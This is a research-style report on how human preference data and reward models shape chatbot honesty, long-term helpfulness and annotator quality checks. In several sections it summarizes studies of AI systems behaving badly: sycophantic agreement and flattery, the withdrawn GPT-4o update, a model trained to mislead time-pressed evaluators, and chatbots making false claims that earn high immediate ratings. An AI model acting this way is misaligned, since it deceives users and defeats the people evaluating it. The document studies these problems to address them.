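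Sycophancy in a chatbot doesn't prove that its preference data is bad, because information in the prompt can also increase it. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests of 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no further training.

### How reward models treat doubt

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes earlier work that attributes chatbots' overconfidence partly to people's preference for answers that sound certain and partly to the text models learn from before any human feedback. An audit of the preferences therefore covers only one possible cause, and the laboratory should test the reward model as well.

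Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions with known answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure", so they penalized an honest admission of doubt. When the correct answer contained such a phrase, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

They also added a suggestion from the user, but only to questions that the reward model otherwise got right. When the suggestion was wrong, the models sided with the user in 24 to 63% of cases.

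Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against doubt by removing a pattern in the models' internal activity that corresponded to hedging. The same approach didn't work for agreement with users, because removing the pattern for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

A reward model can exaggerate weak tendencies in its training data. For the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, including vagueness and jargon, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with a reward model's choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training a chatbot against a reward model increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those that get high rewards. A small weight on agreement in the preference data can therefore have a larger effect on the chatbot than its size suggests.

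### Incentives, knowledge or instructions

A low weight on honesty doesn't prove that pay caused the problem. Annotators may have had no reason to check the facts, or they may have tried and failed. They may also have noticed an error and decided it didn't matter much because nobody told them how important accuracy was.

Hosking and colleagues' study fits all of these explanations. They paid £0.30 for each pair of overall scores and £0.60 for each pair checked for errors, however long it took. Since median earnings were above £13 an hour, a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for a list of errors, which left very little time to look up facts. The workers also weren't specialists, and those who gave overall scores weren't told to consider accuracy.

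No randomized study appears to have varied annotators' pay and measured whether they preferred more honest answers. In the closest experiment, reported in Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers judged whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate, but did not choose between answers. One group could double its hourly pay by getting at least 80% of its ratings right. On difficult sentences, this group was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a group without the bonus, a difference that could easily be chance.

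The bonus seemed to help more with sentences that an AI fact-checker had got wrong, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. This difference was only just statistically significant, and the study made many comparisons, so the result needs replicating. Workers with the bonus also took longer, which suggests they tried harder.

Pay may still matter. All the workers earned an hourly wage and were instructed to value quality over quantity, so they already had less reason to rush than someone on a piece rate. The 80% threshold was also well above average performance, so many workers, like the Chicago students far below the pass mark, may have had little chance of reaching it.

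In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) also paid for accuracy, giving evaluators $3 for a correct judgment about an answer and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words), which would take most people about fifteen minutes to read. In one comparison, they accepted 41% of the wrong answers before the AI model was trained using human judgments and 65% afterward, because the model had become better at defending wrong answers. A bonus evidently isn't enough when people can't check an answer in the time allowed, but nobody in the study had more time, so we can't tell whether the evaluators lacked time or skill.

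**Evidence on knowledge.** Jain and colleagues' workers seemed to improve with practice. In a later round, workers from the same pool were right on 74.1% of the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. That gain was much larger than the one from the bonus, although the better workers may have been more likely to stay.

Expertise also seems to affect how people treat citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary users' votes on chatbots that search the web. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285, and irrelevant ones had almost the same weight, 0.273. On SciArena, where voters had published at least two papers and received an hour of training, supporting citations had a weight of 0.155, and those that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim had a weight of −0.154.

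This is good evidence that people can reward faithfulness to sources, but weaker evidence that expertise is the reason, because the researchers had training for the task, the two sites attract different questions, and SciArena removes most formatting that might distract voters. A fair test would give both groups the same answers to judge.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) comes closer, because it compares crowdworkers and experts on the same summaries. Their agreement coefficient on whether a summary was consistent with its source was −0.35, where zero means no better than chance. The crowdworkers also failed to distinguish consistency from coherence, relevance and fluency. They may have lacked the skill, but hurried workers who gave every quality a similar score would produce the same pattern.

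Hosking and colleagues also asked the workers who had checked for errors to give an overall score. Almost every type of error correlated more strongly with these scores than with scores from people who hadn't checked for errors. Reading a list of errors may have made the workers take them more seriously. But the same workers supplied both the error labels and the scores, which would strengthen the correlation anyway.

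An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives cleaner evidence, though it used AI graders. They trained small language models, some with rubrics that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy, and others with versions that played those values down. The models trained with the first kind of rubric agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause this, so most rubrics would probably have a smaller effect.

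Some annotators may have no settled opinion to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up an answer on the spot, influenced by how the question is put. Removing the least consistent annotators from the data changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A laboratory can look for this problem by having annotators repeat some comparisons a few weeks later. SciArena's researchers made the same choice 94% of the time after at least two weeks.

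Some annotators think about correctness without being paid specifically for it. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of preferences with written reasons, 49.4% of the reasons contain words associated with correctness. That figure probably overstates how often annotators considered the facts, because the words include "complete", "missing" and "understand". An annotator can also call an answer accurate without checking it.

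### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

A laboratory can vary pay, time and instructions in the same experiment. It randomly assigns annotators to a piece rate or an hourly wage with a bonus for accuracy, to five or thirty minutes per pair, and to general instructions or a request to check the facts. It can't randomly assign expertise, so it has to recruit both accountants and nonspecialists and randomize the conditions within each group. Everyone judges pairs that experts have already labeled, and the laboratory compares how often annotators choose the more honest answer across conditions and between the two groups.

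If better pay helps only when people also have thirty minutes, the time limit kept the incentive from working. If accountants improve with better pay and nonspecialists don't, the incentive works only for people who know enough to respond to it. If asking people to check the facts is enough by itself, the earlier annotators probably could and would have checked if asked. Varying one condition at a time would miss the first two patterns.

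The laboratory needs about 350 judgments per condition to detect a rise from 60% to 70% in how often annotators choose the accurate answer. It needs more if each person makes many judgments, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Detecting the combined patterns takes even larger samples.

A laboratory can learn more at little cost by asking some annotators, after they have made their choice, whether either answer contains an error. An annotator who correctly identifies an error in the answer they chose had the knowledge but gave accuracy too little weight. If an annotator can't find the error even with plenty of time and a bonus, the laboratory needs someone with more expertise. The question should come at the end of the session, because annotators who expect it will start looking for errors.

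## Testing whether preference data has lost long-term helpfulness

An expert can check a study plan's facts on the day an annotator judges it, but nobody can tell that day whether the plan will help the student. The exam is sixteen weeks away, and by then the vendor will have paid the annotator, who will probably have left the project. The result also depends on the student, who may ignore a good plan or pass despite a bad one.

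Even if a vendor held back some pay until the exam, one student's result would reveal very little about one judgment. If answer B, with its warning, raised the chance of passing from 50% to 55%, a laboratory would need about 1,600 students per answer to detect the difference reliably. A bonus that depended on a single student would therefore mostly reward luck, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for a measure this noisy is tiny. Training also combines each choice with thousands of others in the reward model, so nobody can trace the chatbot's later successes and failures to a single choice.

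Long-term helpfulness can mean any of the following:

- success across a whole conversation or project, such as thirty messages that leave the student with a workable plan
- the user's later outcome, such as passing the exam or regretting the attempt
- the user's skill and independence, such as being able to solve accounting problems with the chatbot closed

Short-term and long-term helpfulness can conflict. A chatbot that solves every practice question helps a student finish tonight's homework but may leave them less prepared for the exam.

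### Long conversations

Most preference data contains little information about whole conversations. Annotators normally compare alternative answers to the last message only, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on this kind of training. In some projects they choose an answer at every turn, and the conversation continues from the chosen one. If an annotator picks a study plan that promises a student a pass over an answer that suggests moving the exam date, the data will never include the conversation in which the student moved it.

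Cost is the main reason. *MUSIC* (2025) notes that comparing two long conversations takes far more time and effort than comparing two answers, and that widely used datasets mostly contain single exchanges or conversations that differ only at the end. It proposes having software generate pairs of conversations that differ in quality over several turns, with no human annotation. This is much cheaper, but a reward model trained on these pairs can learn only the kinds of difference the designers thought to include.

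For *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations with text and images, crowdworkers first rated single turns on four qualities and then the whole conversation on five. The research team audited 20% of the data. A laboratory can use both kinds of rating to look for conversations in which every answer seemed good but the whole was poor. The crowdworkers still judged the conversations without seeing what happened afterward.

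Laboratories may also see little reward for buying such data. In *AIR* (2025), training on preferences from longer conversations raised the score on one benchmark's second-turn questions by only 0.7 and didn't improve scores on single-turn benchmarks. *AIR* suggests that current benchmarks give too little weight to conversation. A team that relies on those benchmarks would struggle to justify the expense.

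AI agents make the problem worse. An annotator who compares two finished spreadsheets may not see the hundred steps that produced each one or know whether it will still work in its second month of use.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

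OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." The company called this an early assessment and didn't estimate how much each change contributed.

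OpenAI had published a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days of the withdrawal. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight.

Before release, the update had scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the many easy-to-collect ratings more weight than the doubts of a few experts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

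This is only indirect evidence about paid annotators, because the new ratings came from unpaid users and OpenAI didn't say how much of the primary signal came from paid work. But it means pay isn't the only possible cause of the problem. People who judge an answer as soon as they have read it can reward the wrong thing even with no financial reason to hurry, so better pay may not be enough.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over problems such as deception even when user tests looked good. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment," but didn't describe the new measure.

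### Judging after the consequences

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its experience can't show how much the timing of feedback mattered. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) isolated timing in a simulated shop. A customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot can see the features of three televisions, and the customer has to ask about them before buying one or none. In one version the customer rates the chatbot immediately, and in the other only after learning whether the television has the required feature.

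The immediate rating depends on what the customer expects from the television, and the chatbot helped create that expectation. A false claim about resolution can therefore get as good a rating as a true one. Once the customer knows what they bought, the false claim no longer helps the rating. Even a simulated outcome can have this effect, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims.

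Liang and colleagues trained small language models on 10,000 comparisons for each type of task. A larger AI model played the customer, judged the service and simulated the outcomes. The researchers scored each decision as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. If the customer bought a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when one was available for $1,000 scored 0.67.

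In one set of runs, training on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true score of −0.71. Training on ratings made in hindsight produced lower satisfaction (0.41) but a higher true score (0.18). When a smaller and less accurate model simulated the outcomes, the true score was still positive, at 0.12.

The researchers then had 200 people use one of two chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, rated the chatbot again and decided whether to return the product.

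| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have concluded that the chatbots were equally good.

The ratings used for training came from an AI model, so the experiment doesn't establish that paid annotators would have caused the same damage. Success also depended on one fact that an expert could have checked without waiting for the purchase. It is much harder to simulate whether a study plan suits a student, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more complicated situations will need more elaborate simulations.

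They also calculated how much a judgment can miss if it comes too early. Suppose each week counts for γ times as much as the week before. A judgment that covers the first N weeks after the starting one can miss up to a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two chatbots. With γ = 0.9, that is 59% after four weeks and 17% after sixteen. These are worst cases for benefits that build up gradually. If the whole benefit depends on one exam, a judgment made the week before the exam can miss all of it.

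### Ratings now and results later

Few studies have compared people's immediate ratings with what happened to them afterward. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people install a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations. If an email on a similar topic later appeared in their inbox, the extension asked them to rate the conversation again. Over two weeks, this produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those.

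One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Cases like this are a good reason to ask participants twice, but the study is too small to show how common they are. Of the five qualities tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and with five tests that could easily be chance. The repeated questions also made at least one participant more critical of chatbots.

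People don't always notice that an answer has harmed them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might lead someone to adopt false beliefs or to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

Ratings were well below average where users appeared to have acted on such advice or adopted such a judgment, often with signs of regret. For example, some users sent messages Claude had written and later felt "it wasn't me." But ratings were above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Someone who still believes a falsehood has no reason to regret it, so delayed ratings need to be paired with an independent measure of the outcome. The researchers saw only single conversations and couldn't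 follow what happened in users' lives.

Sharma and colleagues also used 360 prompts designed to provoke this behavior to test a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the answers it scored highest didn't much change how often the behavior appeared, so the reward model evidently hadn't learned to encourage it but also did little to prevent it.

Longer trials show that first impressions can change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model to either seek a personal relationship with the user or avoid one. At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points.

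Participants nevertheless became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, although most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. The conversations had no discernible benefit for their mental and social health. This complicates another measure that OpenAI mentioned in August 2025, whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. People may return because a chatbot is useful or because they have become attached to it.

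In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated the two kinds of model as equally helpful throughout. This suggests that annotators should judge which answer is more helpful rather than which they like. But asking about helpfulness isn't always enough. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most of them had twelve conversations about personal decisions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. Participants found the sycophantic AI more helpful and were more inclined to follow its advice. But the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-life social interactions than the neutral group was, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

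That is a small difference on one of many outcomes, and the groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, which probably made sycophancy more harmful than usual. They didn't find out whether the advice worked.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic AI. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

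Following advice doesn't show that it helped, either. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) found that 75% of people who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for twenty minutes later reported following its advice. Two weeks later (the interval given in Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*), their well-being was not significantly better than that of people who had had a casual conversation, according to the paper's abstract.

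### Skill and independence

An answer can solve a user's current problem while making them less able to solve later ones. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) describes randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as math and reading comprehension. AI help improved their performance at first, but without it they did worse and gave up more often.

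These trials compared AI help with no help, whereas an annotator chooses between two AI answers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes a study by Bastani and colleagues that is closer to that choice. High school students with unrestricted AI did better than students without AI on practice problems, but worse on later problems they had to solve without help. An AI tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. An annotator may therefore need to prefer a good hint to a complete solution.

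*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cautions that such studies don't establish a lasting loss of skill. Losing a skill isn't always harmful, either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Guidelines should therefore specify for annotators whether the user is trying to learn or only wants the job done.

### A follow-up test

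A laboratory can test whether its annotators' choices predict later results by following up on a sample of rated conversations. Each user acts on only one answer, so nobody knows how the other would have turned out for that user. The laboratory therefore has to assign the answers at random, because if every user got the preferred one, it would have no other results to compare.

For study plans, the test could work like this:

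1. Choose the outcome and the delay in advance, here the exam result after sixteen weeks. Where there is no exam, the laboratory could measure regret or progress toward the user's goals, as *Position* (2026), a paper on designing chatbots for well-being, proposes.
2. Have annotators compare two plans for each request under their usual contract, and have experts remove any plan that could do serious harm.
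3. Find pairs of willing students who have the same exam, similar knowledge and the same free time, so that either plan would suit both. Toss a coin to decide which student gets the preferred plan.
4. Record the exam results without looking at who had which plan.
5. Set aside the pairs in which both students passed or both failed. In the rest, count how often the student with the preferred plan did worse.

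Suppose 400 pairs of students take part, and in 200 of those pairs one student passes and the other fails. In 120 of those 200 pairs, the student with the rejected plan is the one who passes. The preferred plan therefore does worse in 60% of the 200 pairs, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

The laboratory should compare the share of pairs in which the preferred plan does worse with 50% rather than zero, because two equally good plans would each lose half the time. Even if the preferred plan raised the chance of passing from 45% to 55%, it would still do worse in about 40% of the pairs with different outcomes. The laboratory would expect about 60% if the preferred plan lowered the chance from 55% to 45%.

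A bad result doesn't prove that the annotators were careless. Before the exam, the laboratory should also have experts choose between the same plans, with as much time as they want. If the plans the experts choose do worse in only 40% of the pairs, the annotators probably lacked time, skill or a reason to look closely. If the experts do no better than chance, the outcome may have been unpredictable, and a better contract would probably not have helped. The laboratory would then need to collect judgments after the results are known.

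Missing results can distort the comparison, since students who fail may be less willing to reply. Ibrahim and colleagues lost about 16% of the people in their AI groups within three weeks, though dropout rates didn't differ significantly between groups. A laboratory should compare how many students' results are missing under each plan and, if possible, get results from the exam board with the students' permission.

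It is too late to assign answers at random in old conversations, but the laboratory can still contact users who chose between two answers, show them both again and ask which they would choose now. Some will change their minds for no particular reason, as SciArena's researchers occasionally did. So the laboratory should also ask users who haven't yet acted on the answer, and measure how much more often those who have acted on it change their choice.

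The same design can measure skill if the laboratory replaces the exam result with a short test that students take without the chatbot. To judge a whole conversation, the laboratory can assign the student one of two versions of the chatbot at the first message and keep that version until the conversation ends.

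## Checking annotators' work when there is no answer key

Following up on students takes months, but a vendor has to decide every week which annotators are working carefully. Most comparisons have no answer key. Two careful people may prefer different study plans, so when annotators disagree, one of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Vendors and researchers use five main checks, each of which compares the annotator's labels with a substitute for the missing key.

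| Check | Procedure | What it detects | Shortcut that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | Hide items with known answers among ordinary ones and count correct labels | Random clicking, misread instructions | Spotting the gold questions and working only on those |
| Agreement with an expert | Have an expert label a sample of the annotator's items and count matches | Carelessness and lack of skill, given enough items | A habit that the expert shares |
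| Agreement with peers | Give several annotators the same items and count matches | Random clicking | Guessing what the others will choose |
| Self-consistency | Show the annotator some items twice and count matches | Random clicking, unstable opinions | Any fixed rule, such as choosing the longer answer |
| Peer prediction | Pay for agreement with a peer, minus the agreement their general habits would produce anyway | Random clicking, giving the same label every time | A visible feature that everyone follows |

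An invented project shows how much the choice of check matters. Each pair of answers has a better one, which careful people, including the expert, each choose 80% of the time. The better answer is longer in 60% of pairs. Gold questions are clearer, so careful people get 95% of them right. A careful annotator who sees a pair again weeks later repeats the earlier choice 95% of the time. The table compares this annotator with three careless ones, assuming each annotator's peers work the same way.

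| Annotator | Gold questions right | Matches expert | Matches peers | Matches self | Peer prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 68% | 68% | 95% | 0.18 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 60% | 56% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

All five checks catch the annotator who flips a coin, but the three that need neither an expert nor an answer key give their highest scores to a different annotator who never reads the answers.

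### What makes a good gold question

A gold question needs a clear right answer, because a "wrong" label is no evidence of carelessness when careful people split evenly over a pair. It also has to look like the ordinary items, or annotators can recognize the gold questions and work carefully only on those. The two requirements conflict when most ordinary pairs are close calls, because a pair with an obvious answer then stands out.

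*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes using a reward model to find candidates. Software picks the pairs where the model's predicted probability for answer A is furthest from 50%, and experts can then remove unsuitable ones. The researchers tried this on six preference datasets. In most of them, the reward model predicted the recorded choice more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. (In one of the six, the recorded choices came from ratings by GPT-4, not from people.)

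They also tested two kinds of gold question on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw nine pairs of answers, two of them gold, and picked the safer answer in each. Half the participants got gold questions that looked ordinary. The other half got the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone could earn a bonus by answering the gold questions correctly.

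Among people who saw the ordinary-looking gold questions, those who got both right chose the expected answer in 92.2% of the other pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. Among people who saw the attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was therefore 11 points with the ordinary-looking questions and 7 with the attention checks. This difference is weak evidence, because it is small and each person judged only seven other pairs. Two gold questions are also very few, since someone guessing at random would get both right a quarter of the time.

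The seven other pairs had fairly clear answers too. An annotator can recognize an obviously dangerous answer without opening a syllabus, so the experiment can't show whether people who pass gold questions are careful with hard pairs, where drift does the most damage.

A reward model's biases may also carry over into the gold questions. If the model favors long answers, the pairs it scores most confidently probably include many in which the longer answer counts as correct, and the length rule will then score better than the 60% in the table. Experts can counteract this by writing some of the gold questions. For example, an expert can put the wrong exam date in a tidy, detailed study plan. The plan will look like any other, but the expert will know which answer is right. These questions need to vary, or annotators will learn to check only the date.

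The researchers recommend a few tens of gold questions, up to a hundred. In the invented project, thirty would usually be enough to distinguish a careful annotator, who gets 28 or 29 right, from one who guesses on half the items and gets about 22. Thirty would not reliably expose someone who guesses on one item in five and gets about 26. The pool of gold questions must be much larger than the number each person sees, because workers have noticed repeated gold questions and flagged them.

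### Showing annotators what they missed

Some items take much more work than others, and nobody knows how much until the work is done. An annotator who has to mark every factual error in a study plan may find one or eight. If the annotator stops after two, the marked plan looks the same as a fully checked plan that had only two errors.

Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk drew a box around every face in 140 photographs, each containing 1 to 14 faces. The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered, and scored a missed face as zero. Under an ordinary pay arrangement, the average score was 73.7 out of 100. Scores fell as the number of faces rose, because workers missed more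 faces and drew less accurate boxes.

The researchers then tried several standard remedies. Only visible gold beat the ordinary arrangement, raising the average to 75.5. A visible gold question looks ordinary until the worker answers it. The worker then immediately sees the correct boxes next to their own, with a count of missed faces and false alarms. Neither adjusting pay to the number of faces nor dividing each image among several workers improved the work.

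Hettiachchi and colleagues improved the method by testing workers both at the start and during the job, and by adding warnings and bonuses. This version scored about 7% higher than the usual setup. The improvement could come from workers learning, knowing they were being checked, or responding to the warnings and bonuses, though the reason may not matter to a buyer.

An annotator who reports two of the five errors planted in a study plan would see the other three. This could help with honesty, since people often don't know how thorough a check the buyer expects. It is less suitable for judging whether a reassurance was too confident, because the "correct" answer would be one expert's opinion. Feedback can also bias annotators toward the examples it includes. Once annotators have seen the answer to a gold question, the vendor can't rely on that question to test them and needs a separate hidden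 set to find out whether their work has improved.

### How many items an expert has to check

Gold questions test the annotator on items the buyer chose. An expert can instead label a random sample of the annotator's ordinary items. *How Humans Help LLMs* analyzes how much the share of matches can reveal. In its model, an annotator judges a share η (eta) of items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The chance of matching the expert on an item is then

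(1 + c̄η) / 2

where c̄ measures how clear the pairs are. For a single pair,

c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

where p is the chance that a careful annotator chooses answer A and pₑ is the chance that the expert does. The bar marks the average over all pairs. If careful people are evenly split over every pair, c̄ is zero, and the annotator matches the expert half the time however hard they work.

In the invented project, p and pₑ are 80% when A is the better answer, so c̄ is 0.36. A fully careful annotator matches the expert 68% of the time, and one who flips a coin for a fifth of the items matches 64.4% of the time. The expert would have to check about 1,900 items to tell these two annotators apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction. If careful people chose the better answer 95% of the time, the match rates would be 90.5% and 82.4%, and about 190 items would be enough.

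The researchers estimated the clarity of real pairs from four preference datasets. In three of them (PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), distinguishing careful from careless annotators took 100 to 500 checked items per annotator. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the buyer knows how likely people in general are to choose each answer, and they allow for a more sophisticated test than counting matches.

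An annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week would therefore need a few hundred expert checks every week. The researchers point out that a company with the budget for this could hire the experts to annotate instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts' work.

A laboratory can judge a whole project more easily than it can judge individual annotators. It can spread a few hundred expert checks over all the annotators to estimate how careful they are on average. This estimate can show whether the work got worse after the vendor cut the time allowance, but it won't identify the people who need retraining.

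### Asking the same question twice

The researchers' own proposal is to show annotators some pairs twice. People who disagree with each other can still be consistent with themselves, and the vendor pays only for a second label. The chance that an annotator makes the same choice both times is

(1 + η(1 − δ)) / 2

where δ (delta) allows for careful people changing their minds. On a pair they judge carefully, annotators make a different choice the second time with probability δ/2.

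With δ = 0.1, a fully careful annotator is consistent 95% of the time, and one who flips a coin for a fifth of the items is consistent 86% of the time. Telling them apart takes about 110 repeated pairs, compared with 1,900 expert checks in the invented project. In this model, repeats are more informative than expert checks whenever 1 − δ is greater than c̄, which is likely for subjective comparisons.

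But the buyer has to know δ. SciArena's researchers repeated their choices 94% of the time, which could mean that they were fully careful and δ was 0.12, or that δ was zero and they flipped a coin for 12% of the pairs.

A bigger problem is that the model counts only random labels as careless. Someone who always picks the longer answer is consistent 100% of the time, compared with 95% for the careful annotator. For that score, the formula gives η = 1.11, which would mean the person judged 111% of the items carefully.

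The paper's main analysis doesn't consider fixed rules like this. Its appendix comes close, suggesting that careless work is easier to detect if it follows a predictable pattern. That remark is about expert checks, though. With repeated pairs, a predictable pattern makes careless work look perfect because the annotator gives the same answer each time.

Checking whether annotators make the same choice when they see a pair again is a good way to find people who are tired or clicking at random. It tends to miss people who have settled on an easy criterion, because the shortcuts most likely to cause drift are consistent. An annotator who judges every pair by tidiness, for example, will tend to make the same choice next month.

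A vendor can make the check harder to beat by changing the pair before showing it again. If it reverses the order of the answers, someone who always picks the first one will contradict themselves every time. To catch annotators who choose by length, it can add harmless detail to the shorter answer until it becomes the longer one. A careful annotator should usually stick to the original choice, while someone choosing by length will switch. An expert should review the edited answers first, since padding can make a good answer worse.

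Perfect consistency also justifies an expert check, because with δ = 0.1, a careful annotator has less than a 1% chance of repeating all 100 choices. A perfect score isn't enough to dismiss someone, since some people have very stable opinions or remember the pairs.

### Comparing annotators with one another

Measuring agreement with peers adds little work when a project already collects several labels per item, but an annotator's agreement rate depends on how carefully the peers work. Under the same coin-flip model, two annotators who are careful on shares η₁ and η₂ of their items match with probability (1 + c̄η₁η₂)/2. In the invented project, a fully careful annotator matches fully careful colleagues 68% of the time. The same annotator matches colleagues who are careful on only half their items 59% of the time.

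If annotators are paid for matching their colleagues, and those colleagues follow a shared rule, a careful annotator has a reason to adopt it too. Economists and computer scientists have tried to remove this incentive with peer prediction, a family of payment rules that compare reports in subtler ways than counting matches.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a simple one for tasks with two possible labels. It works like this:

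1. Two annotators label the same item. The score starts at 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.
2. Software looks at other items, which only one of the two has labeled, and works out how often each of them uses each label.
3. It calculates how often two people with those habits would agree by chance, and subtracts that from the score.

Suppose that 20% of answers contain a factual error and annotators have to say whether each one does. Two people who always report "no error" agree every time, but their chance agreement is also 100%, so they score zero. Two careful people who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of answers. Each reports an error in 26% of answers, so their chance agreement is about 62%, and they score about 0.20 per item. An ordinary agreement rate would rank the lazy pair above the careful pair.

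Under this rule, an annotator who expects everyone else to work hard and report honestly does best by doing the same. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no other stable pattern of behavior pays annotators more, provided that all the items look alike before anyone starts work on them. If there is some chance that the peer is a trusted person who always works carefully, it is no longer stable for everyone to guess. This holds even if the system has no record of who the trusted people are.

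The condition that items look alike is hard to meet. Annotators can tell at a glance a request for a joke from a request for a sixteen-week study plan. Dasgupta and Ghosh warn that annotators who can see which tasks are harder have an incentive to work on the easy ones and shirk on the rest. If A and B are equally likely to be better, two annotators who are each right 80% of the time score an average of 0.18 per item. On harder items, where each is right only 60% of the time, they average 0.02, a ninth as much, for at least as much work. The vendor could group similar items and score each group separately, but then it would have to judge their difficulty in advance.

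### When everyone can see a cheap feature

Subtracting chance agreement removes the credit annotators get for always giving the same label, but not the credit for always choosing the longer answer, because those labels vary from pair to pair and still match. If answer A is longer in half the pairs, annotators who choose by length would be expected to agree 50% of the time by chance. They actually agree 100% of the time, so they score 0.50. Careful annotators in the invented project score 0.18.

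Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that this weakness is not specific to one payment rule. They were interested in students grading each other's essays, where every grader can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes almost without reading it. Earlier proofs that honest work earns the highest reward assumed that each person gets only one piece of information about an item, the careful judgment that the buyer wants.

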